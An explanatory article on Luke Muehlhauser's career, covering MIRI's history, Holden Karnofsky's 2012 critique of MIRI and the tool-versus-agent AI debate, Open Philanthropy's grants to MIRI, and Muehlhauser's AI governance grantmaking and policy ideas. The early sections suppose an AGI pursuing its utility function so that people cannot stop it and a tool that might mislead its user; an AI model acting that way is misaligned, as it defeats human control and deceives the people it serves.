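# Luke Muehlhauser's move from MIRI to Open Philanthropy, and his later work and views on AI governance and timelines

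## MIRI, GiveWell and Karnofsky's 2012 criticism

Luke Muehlhauser, known online as lukeprog, is a researcher and grantmaker concerned with the risks of advanced AI. From November 2011 to June 2015 he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit working to make very capable AI safe. He then took a general research post at GiveWell, a charity evaluator. He later came to lead grantmaking on AI governance (the laws, policies, norms and institutions that shape how people build and use AI) at Open Philanthropy, a funder that grew out of GiveWell. In 2012, three years before Muehlhauser's move, GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI and told donors that withholding money from it would probably help its mission more than donating.

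Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SI). According to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's official purpose was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI. "Friendly" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI whose goals fit human values. MIRI ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. Many of its visiting fellows first heard of MIRI through LessWrong, a forum about rationality that Yudkowsky started in 2009.

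Singularity University bought the Summit in December 2012, and MIRI agreed to give up its old name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. MIRI (2013) announced its new name the following month, explaining that researchers had warned it against names that sounded narrow or "partisan". The Center for Applied Rationality had by then taken over MIRI's rationality training, leaving MIRI with research as its only activity. When its new website opened in February, MIRI described the change as a move from "movement-building" to technical research.

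Muehlhauser was in charge during all of this, though he had arrived only in April 2011, as an intern. MIRI hired him as a research fellow that September and made him executive director in November. He had never managed anything before. One LessWrong commenter was amazed that an organisation would hand control to "an untrained intern with essentially zero external status".

Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell in 2007 to find charities with proven, cost-effective programmes, mostly in international aid. MIRI fell outside that scope until September 2011, when GiveWell announced GiveWell Labs, a project open to any kind of giving. GiveWell then owed an answer to the people who kept asking about MIRI. Labs was renamed Open Philanthropy in 2014, with the foundation Good Ventures as its largest funding partner, and is now called Coefficient Giving.

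### The argument about Friendly AI

In May 2012, Karnofsky explained in a LessWrong post, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, why GiveWell did not plan to recommend MIRI. He wrote that the decision was GiveWell's but the arguments were his alone. He had sent Muehlhauser a draft, and he included Muehlhauser's response at the top of the post. Muehlhauser generally agreed that the complaints were either correct, especially about past organisational competence, or incorrect but ones that MIRI had never answered in clear writing. Karnofsky counted this in MIRI's favour.

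Karnofsky began by restating the argument he meant to criticise. According to that argument, someone may build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way, within 20 to 100 years. It will probably act to maximise a utility function, a score that ranks possible states of the world, and people will be unable to stop it. Because the things humans value are a tiny part of what is possible, almost any utility function chosen without great care would lead to humanity's destruction. Somebody therefore has to work out a theory of Friendliness before the first AGI runs.

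Karnofsky wrote that he would have found MIRI's case strong enough to invest in if the only objections had been the usual doubts about this story, such as whether AGI is near or whether it would attack people when it could bargain with them. He based his criticism on other objections.

Karnofsky's first objection was that an AGI built to be Friendly would still be extraordinarily dangerous. He thought switching it on would have a more than 90% chance of ending in catastrophe, even if MIRI had a formal argument that its design was safe and a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked it. He borrowed an analogy to cryptography from the LessWrong writer Wei Dai. After decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or that formalise the wrong notion of security. An AGI's designers might also perfectly formalise values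 that lead to disaster, or give the machine a flawed model of the world. More generally, Karnofsky believed that complex plans fail when nobody can test them along the way. He admitted that he had no tight argument for the 90% figure, and it is best read as a measure of how strongly he held that belief.

In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser (2012) agreed that Friendly AI is very hard and gave further reasons. An AI's values might change for the worse as it revised its basic picture of the world, or the whole idea might be incoherent. But he argued that unless there was a safer alternative, the objection amounted to saying that Friendliness theory can at best reduce the risk, which MIRI had said all along. Karnofsky disagreed, because even if his own proposed alternative failed, there might be safer approaches that MIRI had not thought of. This seems logically correct,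 though a donor cannot do much with an approach nobody has described.

Karnofsky's alternative was a "tool", such as Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program isn't designed to make anyone take that route, so misleading the user would serve no purpose.

Karnofsky distinguished a tool from an "agent" by what each does after calculating which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data. An agent takes that action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable consequences and other actions that score well. He thought programmers could separate the calculation from the execution in nearly all existing software, and so could leave the execution out. He also argued that a tool-AGI could help people design a safe agent later, and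 so make earlier Friendliness theory redundant. He found almost nothing from MIRI on the distinction. He concluded that MIRI was promoting a more dangerous path than ordinary software development. He thought its work was far more likely to have no effect on the risk of extinction than to change it, but that any effect would be to raise the risk.

Yudkowsky answered the tool AI argument himself, in a separate post. He doubted that having a tool display its plans to humans was as safe as it sounds. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, no human can verify the claim by looking at the sequence. If the programmers then require plans that people will understand and accept, they have written a new goal about the user's beliefs, and that goal can go wrong in its own ways. He concluded that building a safe tool would require much the same experts as building a safe agent.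 He also pointed out that plenty of software already acts without human approval, including stability control in cars and high-frequency trading programs, and that none of the prominent AI researchers he listed had seen tools as the obvious solution.

His point about verification seems the strongest of these. The Google Maps example is reassuring because a driver can judge a route at a glance, but it becomes less reassuring as plans get too complex for the person reading them to judge.

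Muehlhauser also argued from incentives that even if six careful teams built only tools, a seventh could still build an agent, because agents are powerful. Karnofsky had anticipated a similar argument, writing that a team reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would hardly slow down to apply Friendliness theory, so the remedy would be security measures to stop people from launching such systems.

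When a commenter under his reply asked whether governments could simply ban dangerous research, Muehlhauser said that a worldwide ban would be unenforceable. He argued that nuclear weapons need rare material and heavy equipment that inspectors can track, whereas AI research needs "a few computers", and nobody could easily tell dangerous code from harmless code. He added that the military and commercial incentives were huge. A total ban is only one thing a government might do, but in 2012 Muehlhauser, who later worked on AI governance, was plainly not looking to the state for a solution.

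Karnofsky also objected that MIRI's scenario depended on many uncertain assumptions all being true. It seemed to require a sudden jump to AGI. If specialised AI improved step by step instead, it might change the world so much that theory written in 2012 would be useless. He compared some of MIRI's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. Ordinary engineering might also remove the problem, since programmers already judge the intelligence of a system like Siri by how helpful it is. He thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking nonsensical, irrelevant or unimportant.

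Muehlhauser replied that Karnofsky had understandably misread the plan. A Friendly AI team would build up expertise, including expertise about which research was likely to stay relevant, rather than commit itself to one design. He argued that machines will eventually perform most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research done now can improve the odds, whether or not there is a sudden jump. This position is much easier to defend, but Karnofsky commented under the reply that the broader MIRI's mission was, the more impressive MIRI had to be as an organisation before a donor should trust it.

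### The organisation's record

Karnofsky had many criticisms of MIRI's competence, and Muehlhauser accepted most of them. Karnofsky took the weakness of MIRI's published arguments as evidence about its competence, since persuading people was one of its main jobs. Muehlhauser partly agreed. He noted that before September 2011, a newcomer who wanted the basics had to read either an academic book chapter or Yudkowsky's collected LessWrong essays, which run to more than a million words. Muehlhauser had since written a plain-language introduction.

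Karnofsky also found few impressive endorsements of MIRI. Supporters pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he found no statement from either that backed MIRI's specific views, and he suspected both disagreed with them. Muehlhauser conceded the general point and said MIRI had not tried very hard to get endorsements.

A third complaint was that MIRI lacked what Karnofsky called feedback loops, meaning ways for a group to find out whether it is any good. He said that MIRI had set itself no clear measures of success and had passed up chances to prove itself on something smaller, such as a commercial product, yet its people seemed to believe they were unusually rational. Muehlhauser answered that a group forecasting 30 years ahead cannot get quick feedback on its main work, but he admitted that MIRI's staff, himself included, had often overestimated their own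 rationality. He explained that MIRI had spent only a small share of its time on research because it needed to build a community first, as a serious research team would cost at least a few million dollars a year.

MIRI had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky saw this as a major failure of hiring or internal controls, and he had found no satisfactory public account of it. Muehlhauser, who had not been at MIRI at the time, dated the theft to 2010, but Timelines dates its discovery to November 2009, when Amy Willey Labenz uncovered it as an intern. By May 2012 MIRI had won court judgments for much of the money and had three or four people regularly checking its consolidated accounts, but it still had no independent audit. In the comments under Muehlhauser's reply, MIRI's side explained that it first had to hire a bookkeeper to put the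 books in order.

Muehlhauser responded most fully in a long comment under Karnofsky's post, comparing MIRI before September 2011 with MIRI eight months later. By then it had a strategic plan, a working donor database, monthly progress reports, staff work logs, expense tracking for its big projects and a written list of the research problems it was working on. He claimed only that MIRI was "finally reaching a 'basic' level of organizational function".

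The list started a public argument within MIRI. Yudkowsky wrote that the improvements could not have happened without the larger budgets of recent years. Muehlhauser disagreed and went through the items one by one to show how little most of them had cost. Many came straight from *Nonprofits for Dummies*. When he became director and called MIRI's advisors, most of them told him that nobody from the institute had ever asked for their advice. He wrote that the obstacle had been "a gap in general rationality", which was more or less Karnofsky's criticism. He added that as an intern in April 2011 he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that people donate. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had meant only that he had known he could not run the organisation, and that the money had kept it going until it found someone who could.

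Muehlhauser had been in charge for six months when the criticism appeared, and he agreed with much of it. Karnofsky had called him and the new development director an improvement. Karnofsky also described reducing the risk of human extinction as a promising area for philanthropy and said that GiveWell Labs would look into it. He rejected the argument, common among MIRI's supporters, that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation given the stakes, but MIRI's own leaders rejected it too.

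### What still divided them in January 2014

Less than two years later, Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky met to find out where they differed. *Conversation between Luke Muehlhauser, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Holden Karnofsky, about existential risk* (2014) begins with their choice of terms. MIRI cared about existential risks, which would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Karnofsky preferred to speak of global catastrophic risks, a wider class, because he doubted that anyone could tell in advance which disasters humanity would recover from.

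Muehlhauser suggested that his real disagreement with Karnofsky might be about how much one can figure out about the future. "I think that's our main disagreement," Karnofsky replied. He thought that people who try to picture where history is going have a very bad track record, while people who simply do something good have a very good one. He would therefore list the possible disasters, look into all of them, and keep funding things that were good on ordinary grounds. He also pointed out that he advised a philanthropist and needed breadth, whereas MIRI was free to specialise.

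Muehlhauser worried that economic growth speeds up work on AGI more than work on making it safe, because many people can build AGI in parallel while safety research has to proceed step by step. Karnofsky thought growth was good on balance, and compared MIRI to people who fear a giant wave because of one fish it is pushing along. He allowed that he might be wrong about the fish, but he did not share MIRI's confidence. He also thought that AGI, if it came, was overwhelmingly likely to turn out well. All three thought their different pictures of how AI would develop might explain the whole dispute.

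Even so, Karnofsky told Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky that he had revised some of his criticisms of MIRI since 2012, though not all of them. He called work on existential risks a great opportunity with nowhere near enough funding, and said he expected to put money into the area.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky described the rest of his change of mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, published by Open Philanthropy in 2016. The most important part concerned his view of experts and had little to do with tools and agents. In 2012 he had assumed that any important subject has experts, and that if they ignored MIRI, they probably had strong arguments against it that they hadn't bothered to write down. His best guess was that those arguments resembled his own about tools.

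After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in AI and began to suspect that the arguments did not exist. His friends' colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's questions, or afraid that discussing them would look unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risks.

The reception of *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, did the most to change Karnofsky's mind. He had skimmed the book before publication and thought its message very similar to MIRI's, only clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but it received a lot of praise, and Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that matching an AI's goals to human values was a real problem. The criticisms Karnofsky saw did not persuade him, and none of the researchers made his argument about tools. A conference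 on AI risk in early 2015 convinced him that his guess about hidden counterarguments had been false, though he did not read the broadly worded open letter that followed it as an endorsement of Bostrom.

Technical progress had meanwhile weakened the tool argument. Karnofsky had learned more about deep learning, in which a network of many layers learns from data, and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Reinforcement learning might make it much easier to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Both methods also made it very hard to see how a system reached its answers, and his 2012 proposal had relied on people being able to see this. He still saw some potential in tools, but also a greater risk that they would prove infeasible.

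Karnofsky credits MIRI with improving its operations and above all its focus, which had been among his complaints, but he lists this among several secondary factors in his change of view on AI risk. Timelines reports that others credited Muehlhauser with turning MIRI around. That may well be fair, but by Karnofsky's account a better-run MIRI would not have been enough to change his mind. His account is a reconstruction after the fact, though he was frank about less flattering influences, such as sharing a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute. He considered his social circle a minor factor. Open Philanthropy did eventually fund MIRI, giving it more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

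By early 2015, Karnofsky had come to think the danger was real, and that nobody had clearly put more thought into it than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff. But the open letter and a large gift from Elon Musk were drawing attention to the field, and he was unsure whether it still needed a philanthropist's help. He was still undecided when Muehlhauser left MIRI a few months later.

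## Why Muehlhauser left in 2015

MIRI announced on 6 May 2015 that Muehlhauser was leaving for a research job at GiveWell. Nate Soares, a research fellow who had joined from Google a little over a year earlier, took over as executive director on 1 June, the day Muehlhauser was due to start at GiveWell. MIRI's board, which included Muehlhauser, supported Soares unanimously.

In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser told MIRI's supporters that he was taking the job because of his "passion for doing research". He thought GiveWell did important work and, like MIRI, was an excellent cultural fit for him. When the board asked him to become director in 2011, he had been reluctant to give up a research position but wanted to do what best served MIRI's mission. He wrote that his enthusiasm for MIRI's work remained "as strong as ever" and promised to keep supporting it with money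 and as a close advisor.

In the *June 2015 Newsletter*, Muehlhauser (2015) repeated the promise and linked to further details of his move. Those details may well settle some questions that the letter leaves open. Without them, the evidence about his motives consists of the letter, the newsletter, and what he and others said and did around that time.

Muehlhauser would probably have praised MIRI in his farewell letter whatever he thought of it, because he was writing to donors and inviting researchers and managers to apply for jobs there. His remarks about his own taste for research deserve a bit more trust, since he didn't need to mention his reluctance in 2011, and the people who had been on the board at the time could have contradicted him.

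### What Soares planned to do

Soares presented himself as carrying on Muehlhauser's work. He wrote in *Introductions* that MIRI had improved greatly under Muehlhauser, who had spent the previous year or so tightening its daily operations with the management team. One of Soares's top priorities was to hire more researchers. MIRI had only three at the time, and a fourth, Jessica Taylor, was due to start in August.

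On 11 June, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. When someone asked what he would do differently, he said the biggest change would probably be more engagement with mainstream academia. He thought Muehlhauser would probably have done the same after growing the research team a bit. Journals had rejected several of MIRI's papers because of what Soares called their "weird AI motivation", but he expected fewer such rejections now that Bostrom's book and the early 2015 conference on AI risk had made the subject respectable.

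Soares also listed lessons that Muehlhauser had tried to teach him, and pointed to Karnofsky's 2012 criticism for examples of the institute's old mistakes. The lessons were that a director should automate or outsource busywork, always work on whatever is holding the organisation back most, and rely less on his own theories and more on advice from people who have succeeded at something similar. Soares added that it remained to be seen whether he had learned any of this.

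Another participant asked what somebody should be working on that nobody was. Soares answered "Policy work / international coordination." He explained that besides working out how to build an AI with the right goals, somebody had to make sure that people built that AI and not another one, which an international arms race would make much harder. Elsewhere in the session he said he could see only two kinds of path to a good outcome, solving the technical problem or achieving a very large amount of global coordination. He found the technical path slightly more promising, but strongly supported attempts to improve the chances of coordination. As director he expected to think much more about coordination and much less about specific mathematical problems.

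These were Soares's opinions, and Muehlhauser did not mention policy in either of his farewell messages, so they do not show that his own later turn towards governance had already begun.

### A preference for research

Muehlhauser's own explanation of the move is the simplest. He had been a reluctant director, and GiveWell offered him a general research post. Others described the move the same way. In *MIRI's New Executive Director*, Krakovna (2015) wished him success in his research. She was writing on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had worked with him, but she may simply have been repeating MIRI's announcement.

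He had also admired GiveWell's kind of research for some time. In *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Karnofsky for MIRI's blog about how GiveWell estimates the effects of charitable programmes. He remarked that GiveWell had gained respect for its analyses of things that are hard to quantify. The interview came little more than a year after Karnofsky had advised donors against giving to MIRI, so the farewell letter's remarks about cultural fit were probably sincere.

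Muehlhauser wanted to do research, and since MIRI was a research institute, he could in principle have stepped down as director and stayed on as a researcher. He may have left because MIRI no longer had much room for the research he wanted to do. By 2015 its research was mathematics, and in his letter he asked for applicants from mathematics and computer science. His own writing for MIRI, such as the plain-language introduction and the reply to Karnofsky, was of a different kind. This explanation is an inference, since he did not give it in the letter.

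The directorship may also have been an awkward job for anyone who preferred research. Years later MIRI promoted Malo Bourgon from chief operating officer to chief executive, and Soares became president. MIRI explained that Soares had long focused on strategy and research while Bourgon ran much of the organisation day to day.

### Doubts about the technical agenda

Muehlhauser might instead have lost confidence in MIRI's technical agenda, its mathematical research on how to build AI systems whose goals match human interests. In his question session, Soares divided the problem into three parts: how to build an AI that reliably pursues any goal at all, even one as simple as making as much diamond as possible; how to build an AI that helps people correct its flaws; and how to build an AI that can safely learn human values from training data. He admitted that he would not know how to write a program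 for the diamond goal even with unlimited computing power.

Muehlhauser could have decided by 2015 that MIRI's technical agenda mattered less than before without thinking it mistaken. It is natural to suspect that he had lost faith in it, since he left the only organisation doing this work full-time and joined one whose co-founder had doubted its value. But although he had helped turn MIRI towards technical research, his reasons in 2013 only partly concerned the mathematics. He doubted that MIRI would itself build most of a Friendly AI. He hoped that hard technical problems would attract very able people, some of whom would later work on strategy, and that published results would get academics to listen to MIRI. By 2015 academics were paying attention to the subject anyway, thanks largely to Bostrom.

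There is no direct evidence that Muehlhauser had come to regard MIRI's technical agenda as a dead end, and his choice of successor counts against it. Soares had written a dozen papers in the past year, half of them as primary author, and six of the dozen were for the agenda. Muehlhauser told supporters that Soares had been the top choice and that he would share everything he thought he had learned about running a research institute. If he had lost faith in the agenda, helping to hand MIRI to one of its main authors would have been very odd. His part in the handover seems much better evidence of his view than his professed enthusiasm, because it was something he did.

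His other gestures are harder to interpret. After announcing his departure, he still wrote posts for MIRI about its research, including one on a conference in Cambridge where at least six talks had directly discussed issues from MIRI's research agenda. But publicising such work was part of his job until the end of May. His promise to keep donating would be stronger evidence if he kept it, since doing so would have cost him money.

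### Working inside a funder

Muehlhauser may also have thought he could do more good from inside an organisation that advised large donors. He knew that GiveWell had little expertise on existential risk. MIRI (2014) published an edited email exchange in which Karnofsky imagined an argument between himself and LessWrong readers. When the readers ask why he isn't recommending work on existential risk, Karnofsky's character replies that he doesn't know anything about it, has many questions, and may be able to answer them some day.

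In 2013 Muehlhauser had argued that large funders tend to support a cause once somebody has gathered good evidence that it is worthwhile. He thought that gathering this evidence sooner for existential risk would bring in money sooner, and that GiveWell had a lot of catching up to do. Given that belief, a research job at GiveWell was an obvious way to be useful. Soares seems to have had similar hopes of GiveWell. When asked in June where else money should go, he said he would like lots of it to go to lots of other people, and that he was happy to leave the details to GiveWell, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures.

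Still, Muehlhauser did not say he left to gain influence over grants. He came closest when he called GiveWell's work important, but that could equally have referred to its work on malaria nets. His new job did not put him in charge of any AI funding, and Karnofsky had not yet decided whether to fund work on AI risk.

This explanation looks better in hindsight than it is. *Luke Muehlhauser*, by Natália, Crowley and Kristoffersson, describes him as leading Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance and policy, and anyone who knows this will tend to see a plan in the 2015 move. He may have had one, but it seems more likely that he wanted to do research again, and that the chance to inform a large donor made GiveWell more attractive than other places where he could have done it. The two motives are compatible, but he stated only his wish to do research again.

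### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy recommended its first grant to MIRI in 2016, more than a year after Muehlhauser's move, so if he hoped the move would bring MIRI money, it did not do so quickly. The grant was for $500,000 and came with severe criticism. Open Philanthropy had considered and rejected giving about $1.5 million a year for two years. It explained the decision at length because it and others had found MIRI's work so hard to assess.

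MIRI had submitted five of its best recent results, all from its technical agenda, by then known as Agent Foundations. Four concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning reasonable probabilities to logical statements that would take too much computation to verify. Open Philanthropy's technical advisors and eight outside academics reviewed the papers. Daniel Dewey, its programme officer for AI risk, also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda.

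Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. Its advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that changes society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Open Philanthropy also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic communication had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the whole problem.

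Open Philanthropy gave the money anyway, partly because it did not fully trust its own assessment. Few people were qualified to judge the work, and Paul Christiano, the advisor who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic about it. Open Philanthropy also wanted to recognise MIRI for describing the problem of matching an AI's values to human ones years before most others paid attention, and to keep some researchers looking for ways standard approaches could fail.

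MIRI (2016) called the reviewers' criticisms generally reasonable, but thought the reviewers had underrated two papers that had led to a more significant result, logical induction, which MIRI had not yet published. In October 2017 Open Philanthropy renewed its support at $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. It did so largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical on balance because of its other advisors' views, but it now saw a much stronger case that MIRI's research had a nontrivial chance of being extremely valuable. It also worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement, since it had by then made several others in the field.

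In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another $150,000 to help programmers retrain for work on AI safety. It granted a further $2,652,500 over two years in 2019, and $7,703,750 in 2020. MIRI (2020) said that the 2020 grant was its largest to date and that $1.46 million of it came through a partnership with Ben Delo, co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Together with the rest of the 2019 grant, it would cover roughly 60% of MIRI's predicted budgets for 2020 and 2021.

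None of this shows that Muehlhauser steered money to his old employer. In its 2016 explanation, Open Philanthropy attributed the judgments and decisions mainly to Nick Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky. It considered conflicts of interest, and preferred MIRI's newer papers partly because Christiano might have collaborated on older ones. Yet the main text does not mention Muehlhauser, either as a participant or as someone who had stood aside, although he had run MIRI until the year before. A committee set the amounts of the 2019 and 2020 grants by pooling its members' judgments. Open Philanthropy did not name the members when it described the grants, so its descriptions do not show whether Muehlhauser had a say.

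## From research analyst to governance grantmaker

Muehlhauser spent his first years at Open Philanthropy as a research analyst and then a senior research analyst. Coefficient Giving's staff page lists the social sciences, global catastrophic risks, animal consciousness and forecasting among the subjects he investigated. Open Philanthropy began making grants related to AI governance in about 2015, but he did not lead that work at the time, as he noted in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), which he posted on the EA Forum as lukeprog. He was leading it by July 2021, when he published that post, and had probably taken over by late 2020, when he explained the programme's priorities on Open Philanthropy's behalf.

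Muehlhauser later became managing director for AI governance and policy. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving hired Caleb Watney, co-founder of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to run its public policy work. According to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), Muehlhauser helped recruit Watney to hand over US AI policy to him. Muehlhauser's team became "AI Governance & International Policy", though it may still make some US grants.

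### Paying for knowledge and people

Muehlhauser began *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, which explained the programme, with nuclear history. When the Soviet Union started to break up in 1991, it had more than 27,000 nuclear weapons, and some seemed bound to reach terrorists or hostile states. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, for which Ash Carter and others wrote a report on how to keep control of the arsenal. Shortly before publication, Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced a bill, drafted with Carter's help, to pay for decommissioning the weapons. By 2013 the Nunn-Lugar programme had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads.

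This story would appeal to a funder because the study presumably cost very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that the programme went on to provide, and it was ready when two senators needed it. Muehlhauser used it only to show how much technology governance can achieve, and did not suggest that AI would resemble loose warheads. Still, it is a hand-picked success, and many foundation reports go unread. Unlike Muehlhauser, Carter's team also knew which outcome they wanted, because almost everyone agreed that missing warheads would be bad.

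In AI governance, Muehlhauser often did not know even that much. Tighter regulation in the US and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but it could also shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics more cooperative by raising economic growth, or it might leave less time to prepare. He called this "sign uncertainty", meaning doubt about whether achieving a goal would do good or harm, on top of the usual doubt about whether anyone can achieve it.

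Muehlhauser uses a small calculation to show how a funder compares grants. If a $1 million grant has a 60% chance of doing nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. If half of that 60% is instead a chance of doing 100 units of harm, the expected value falls to 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each. The grant could still do as much good, but a funder with other options would probably spend the money elsewhere.

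Open Philanthropy therefore paid mostly for knowledge and people. It funded research on how AI might develop and which policies would help, for example at GovAI, a research centre. It also paid for scholarships and careers advice, and for experts to advise governments, including through the Wilson Center's AI seminars for congressional staff. It supported direct advocacy for only a few goals, such as raising awareness of how hard it is to be sure that an advanced AI system is safe. Grantees did not have to share Open Philanthropy's interest in transformative AI.

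By mid-2021 Muehlhauser had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field and found very little agreement, perhaps less than a few years earlier. They disagreed even about whether slower AI progress would be safer. He also estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were mainly longtermists, people who give great weight to the far future when deciding what to do now. Most of his grants went to people outside that group, but he found it hard to design research projects for them that would answer a longtermist's questions.

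A commenter called weeatquince was surprised to hear that several people had already tried to work out which goals to pursue. The commenter had seen very little scenario planning or other standard strategic analysis, and people at the main research institutes had said that nobody was doing this work. Both accounts could be true, because private conversations leave outsiders with nothing to read. If so, spending hundreds of hours on such conversations was a poor way to build agreement across a field.

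Two grants that Muehlhauser investigated show how he tried to deal with the problem. Open Philanthropy recommended a $612,185 contract with Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, for projects on AI governance, in the hope that the results would inform its grantmaking strategy. Better research was supposed to lead to better grants, and eventually to better policy. Outsiders can't easily check whether this happened. In 2023 Muehlhauser referred readers to a survey on policy goals that Rethink Priorities had run, although Open Philanthropy's description of the contract does not mention the survey.

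The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, got a much smaller planning grant of $24,350 to explore possible AI governance projects. Open Philanthropy could use a grant this small to learn whether any projects were worth funding before it committed a large amount.

### Twelve policy ideas

In 2020 Muehlhauser wrote that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals to recommend. By April 2023 he had his own list, *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* (Muehlhauser, 2023), in which he recalled his earlier doubts and wrote that much had changed since.

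Most of the ideas concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the chips used to train them. The US government would track advanced chips and require one licence to gather large numbers of them in one place and another to develop a frontier model. Chips would have security features that could help verify compliance, limit use or shut them down remotely. Large computing clusters would have an emergency power switch unconnected to any network, and the government would control exports of the models.

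Developers would have to protect their models from theft, let an independent auditor test them, report certain incidents and accept clearer liability for harm. The government would also fund research on alignment and defensive security, and create a narrow exception to antitrust law so that rival companies could work together on safety.

Many of these rules depend on knowing who has the chips. Muehlhauser warned that the rest could become pointless if developers could train models on undeclared computers. In 2012 he had considered a worldwide ban on dangerous AI research unenforceable, because the research needed so little equipment. But the most capable models now needed so many specialised chips that inspectors might be able to count them. The practical obstacle he had seen in 2012 had become much smaller, though he did not present this as a change of mind, and licensing is much less restrictive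 than a ban.

He was more confident than before, but only enough to name candidates. He wrote that none of the ideas had been scrutinised enough, that any of them might do more harm than good, and that they were his own opinions, not Open Philanthropy's. In a footnote, he said that he had weakly favoured subsidies for US chipmaking and AI research a year earlier, but now weakly expected them to do harm, partly by bringing powerful AI sooner. He thought global regulation was needed but had seen no proposal that looked both feasible and effective. He guessed that the US should act first and then persuade other countries to join, as it had done with its chip export controls of October 2022.

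The next day, Muehlhauser added a paragraph saying that the US generally over-regulates but that AI was an exception because of what experts feared from it. The economist Tyler Cowen still objected. He reprinted the list in Marginal Revolution's *Ideas for regulating AI safety* (2023) and wrote that the chip requirements looked like "a proposal for a complete surveillance society", at least for computers. Muehlhauser had proposed them only for cutting-edge chips, which answers part of the objection, but Cowen was worried about the power to monitor and disable computers remotely.

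### Critics of its influence in Washington

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The article suggested that this network was pushing officials to focus on an AI apocalypse, possibly diverting attention from other problems and benefiting leading AI companies with ties to the network. Lazzaro (2023), in a Fortune newsletter, described the influence as covert. This seems overstated, since Muehlhauser had advertised Open Philanthropy's technology policy fellowship in his 2021 EA Forum post, although few people in Congress would have read it.

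Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, replied that it was separate from Horizon, the institute that ran the fellowship. He said Horizon had started the programme as a consultant to Open Philanthropy until it could set up its own legal entity and pay the fellows directly. According to The New American, he also denied that Open Philanthropy had a say in choosing, training or placing the fellows. His reply addresses who gave the fellows instructions, but the financial tie remains. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later put Open Philanthropy's seed funding for Horizon at $2.9 million.

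The AI researcher Deborah Raji objected more substantially that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it would entrench the leading firms. Licensing was one of Muehlhauser's 12 ideas, and when he published them he was on the board of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. He had disclosed this and had no pay or shares from the company. But licensing can protect incumbents whatever its supporters intend, and his short post did not discuss that risk. Anthropic later announced that he was leaving the board to focus on Open Philanthropy, and he reportedly said the seat conflicted with its policy work.

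Muehlhauser gave critics a fuller answer in a November 2024 forum post, *lukeprog's Quick takes*. He wrote that Open Philanthropy's AI teams spent almost no time advocating specific policies themselves and that its grantees often disagreed with each other. He called frontier AI companies' safety precautions inadequate and said that Open Philanthropy had directed money to organisations that regularly supported policies nearly all of those companies seemed to oppose.

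Muehlhauser eventually posted a list of staff and grantees criticising AI companies after a reader asked for examples. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, questioned some of the names, and Muehlhauser conceded that two were journalists at a publication Open Philanthropy had never funded. Most of the other examples were social media posts by individuals. They show that grantees felt free to criticise the companies, but not how often their organisations opposed the companies on policy.

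### Good Ventures and the political right

In the same post, Muehlhauser wrote that AI policy work aimed at conservatives was "especially urgent and neglected", and that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre opportunities to "several funders". A reader pointed out that he had not said whether these included Good Ventures. Five days later, Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Another reader asked which kinds, but got no answer in the thread.

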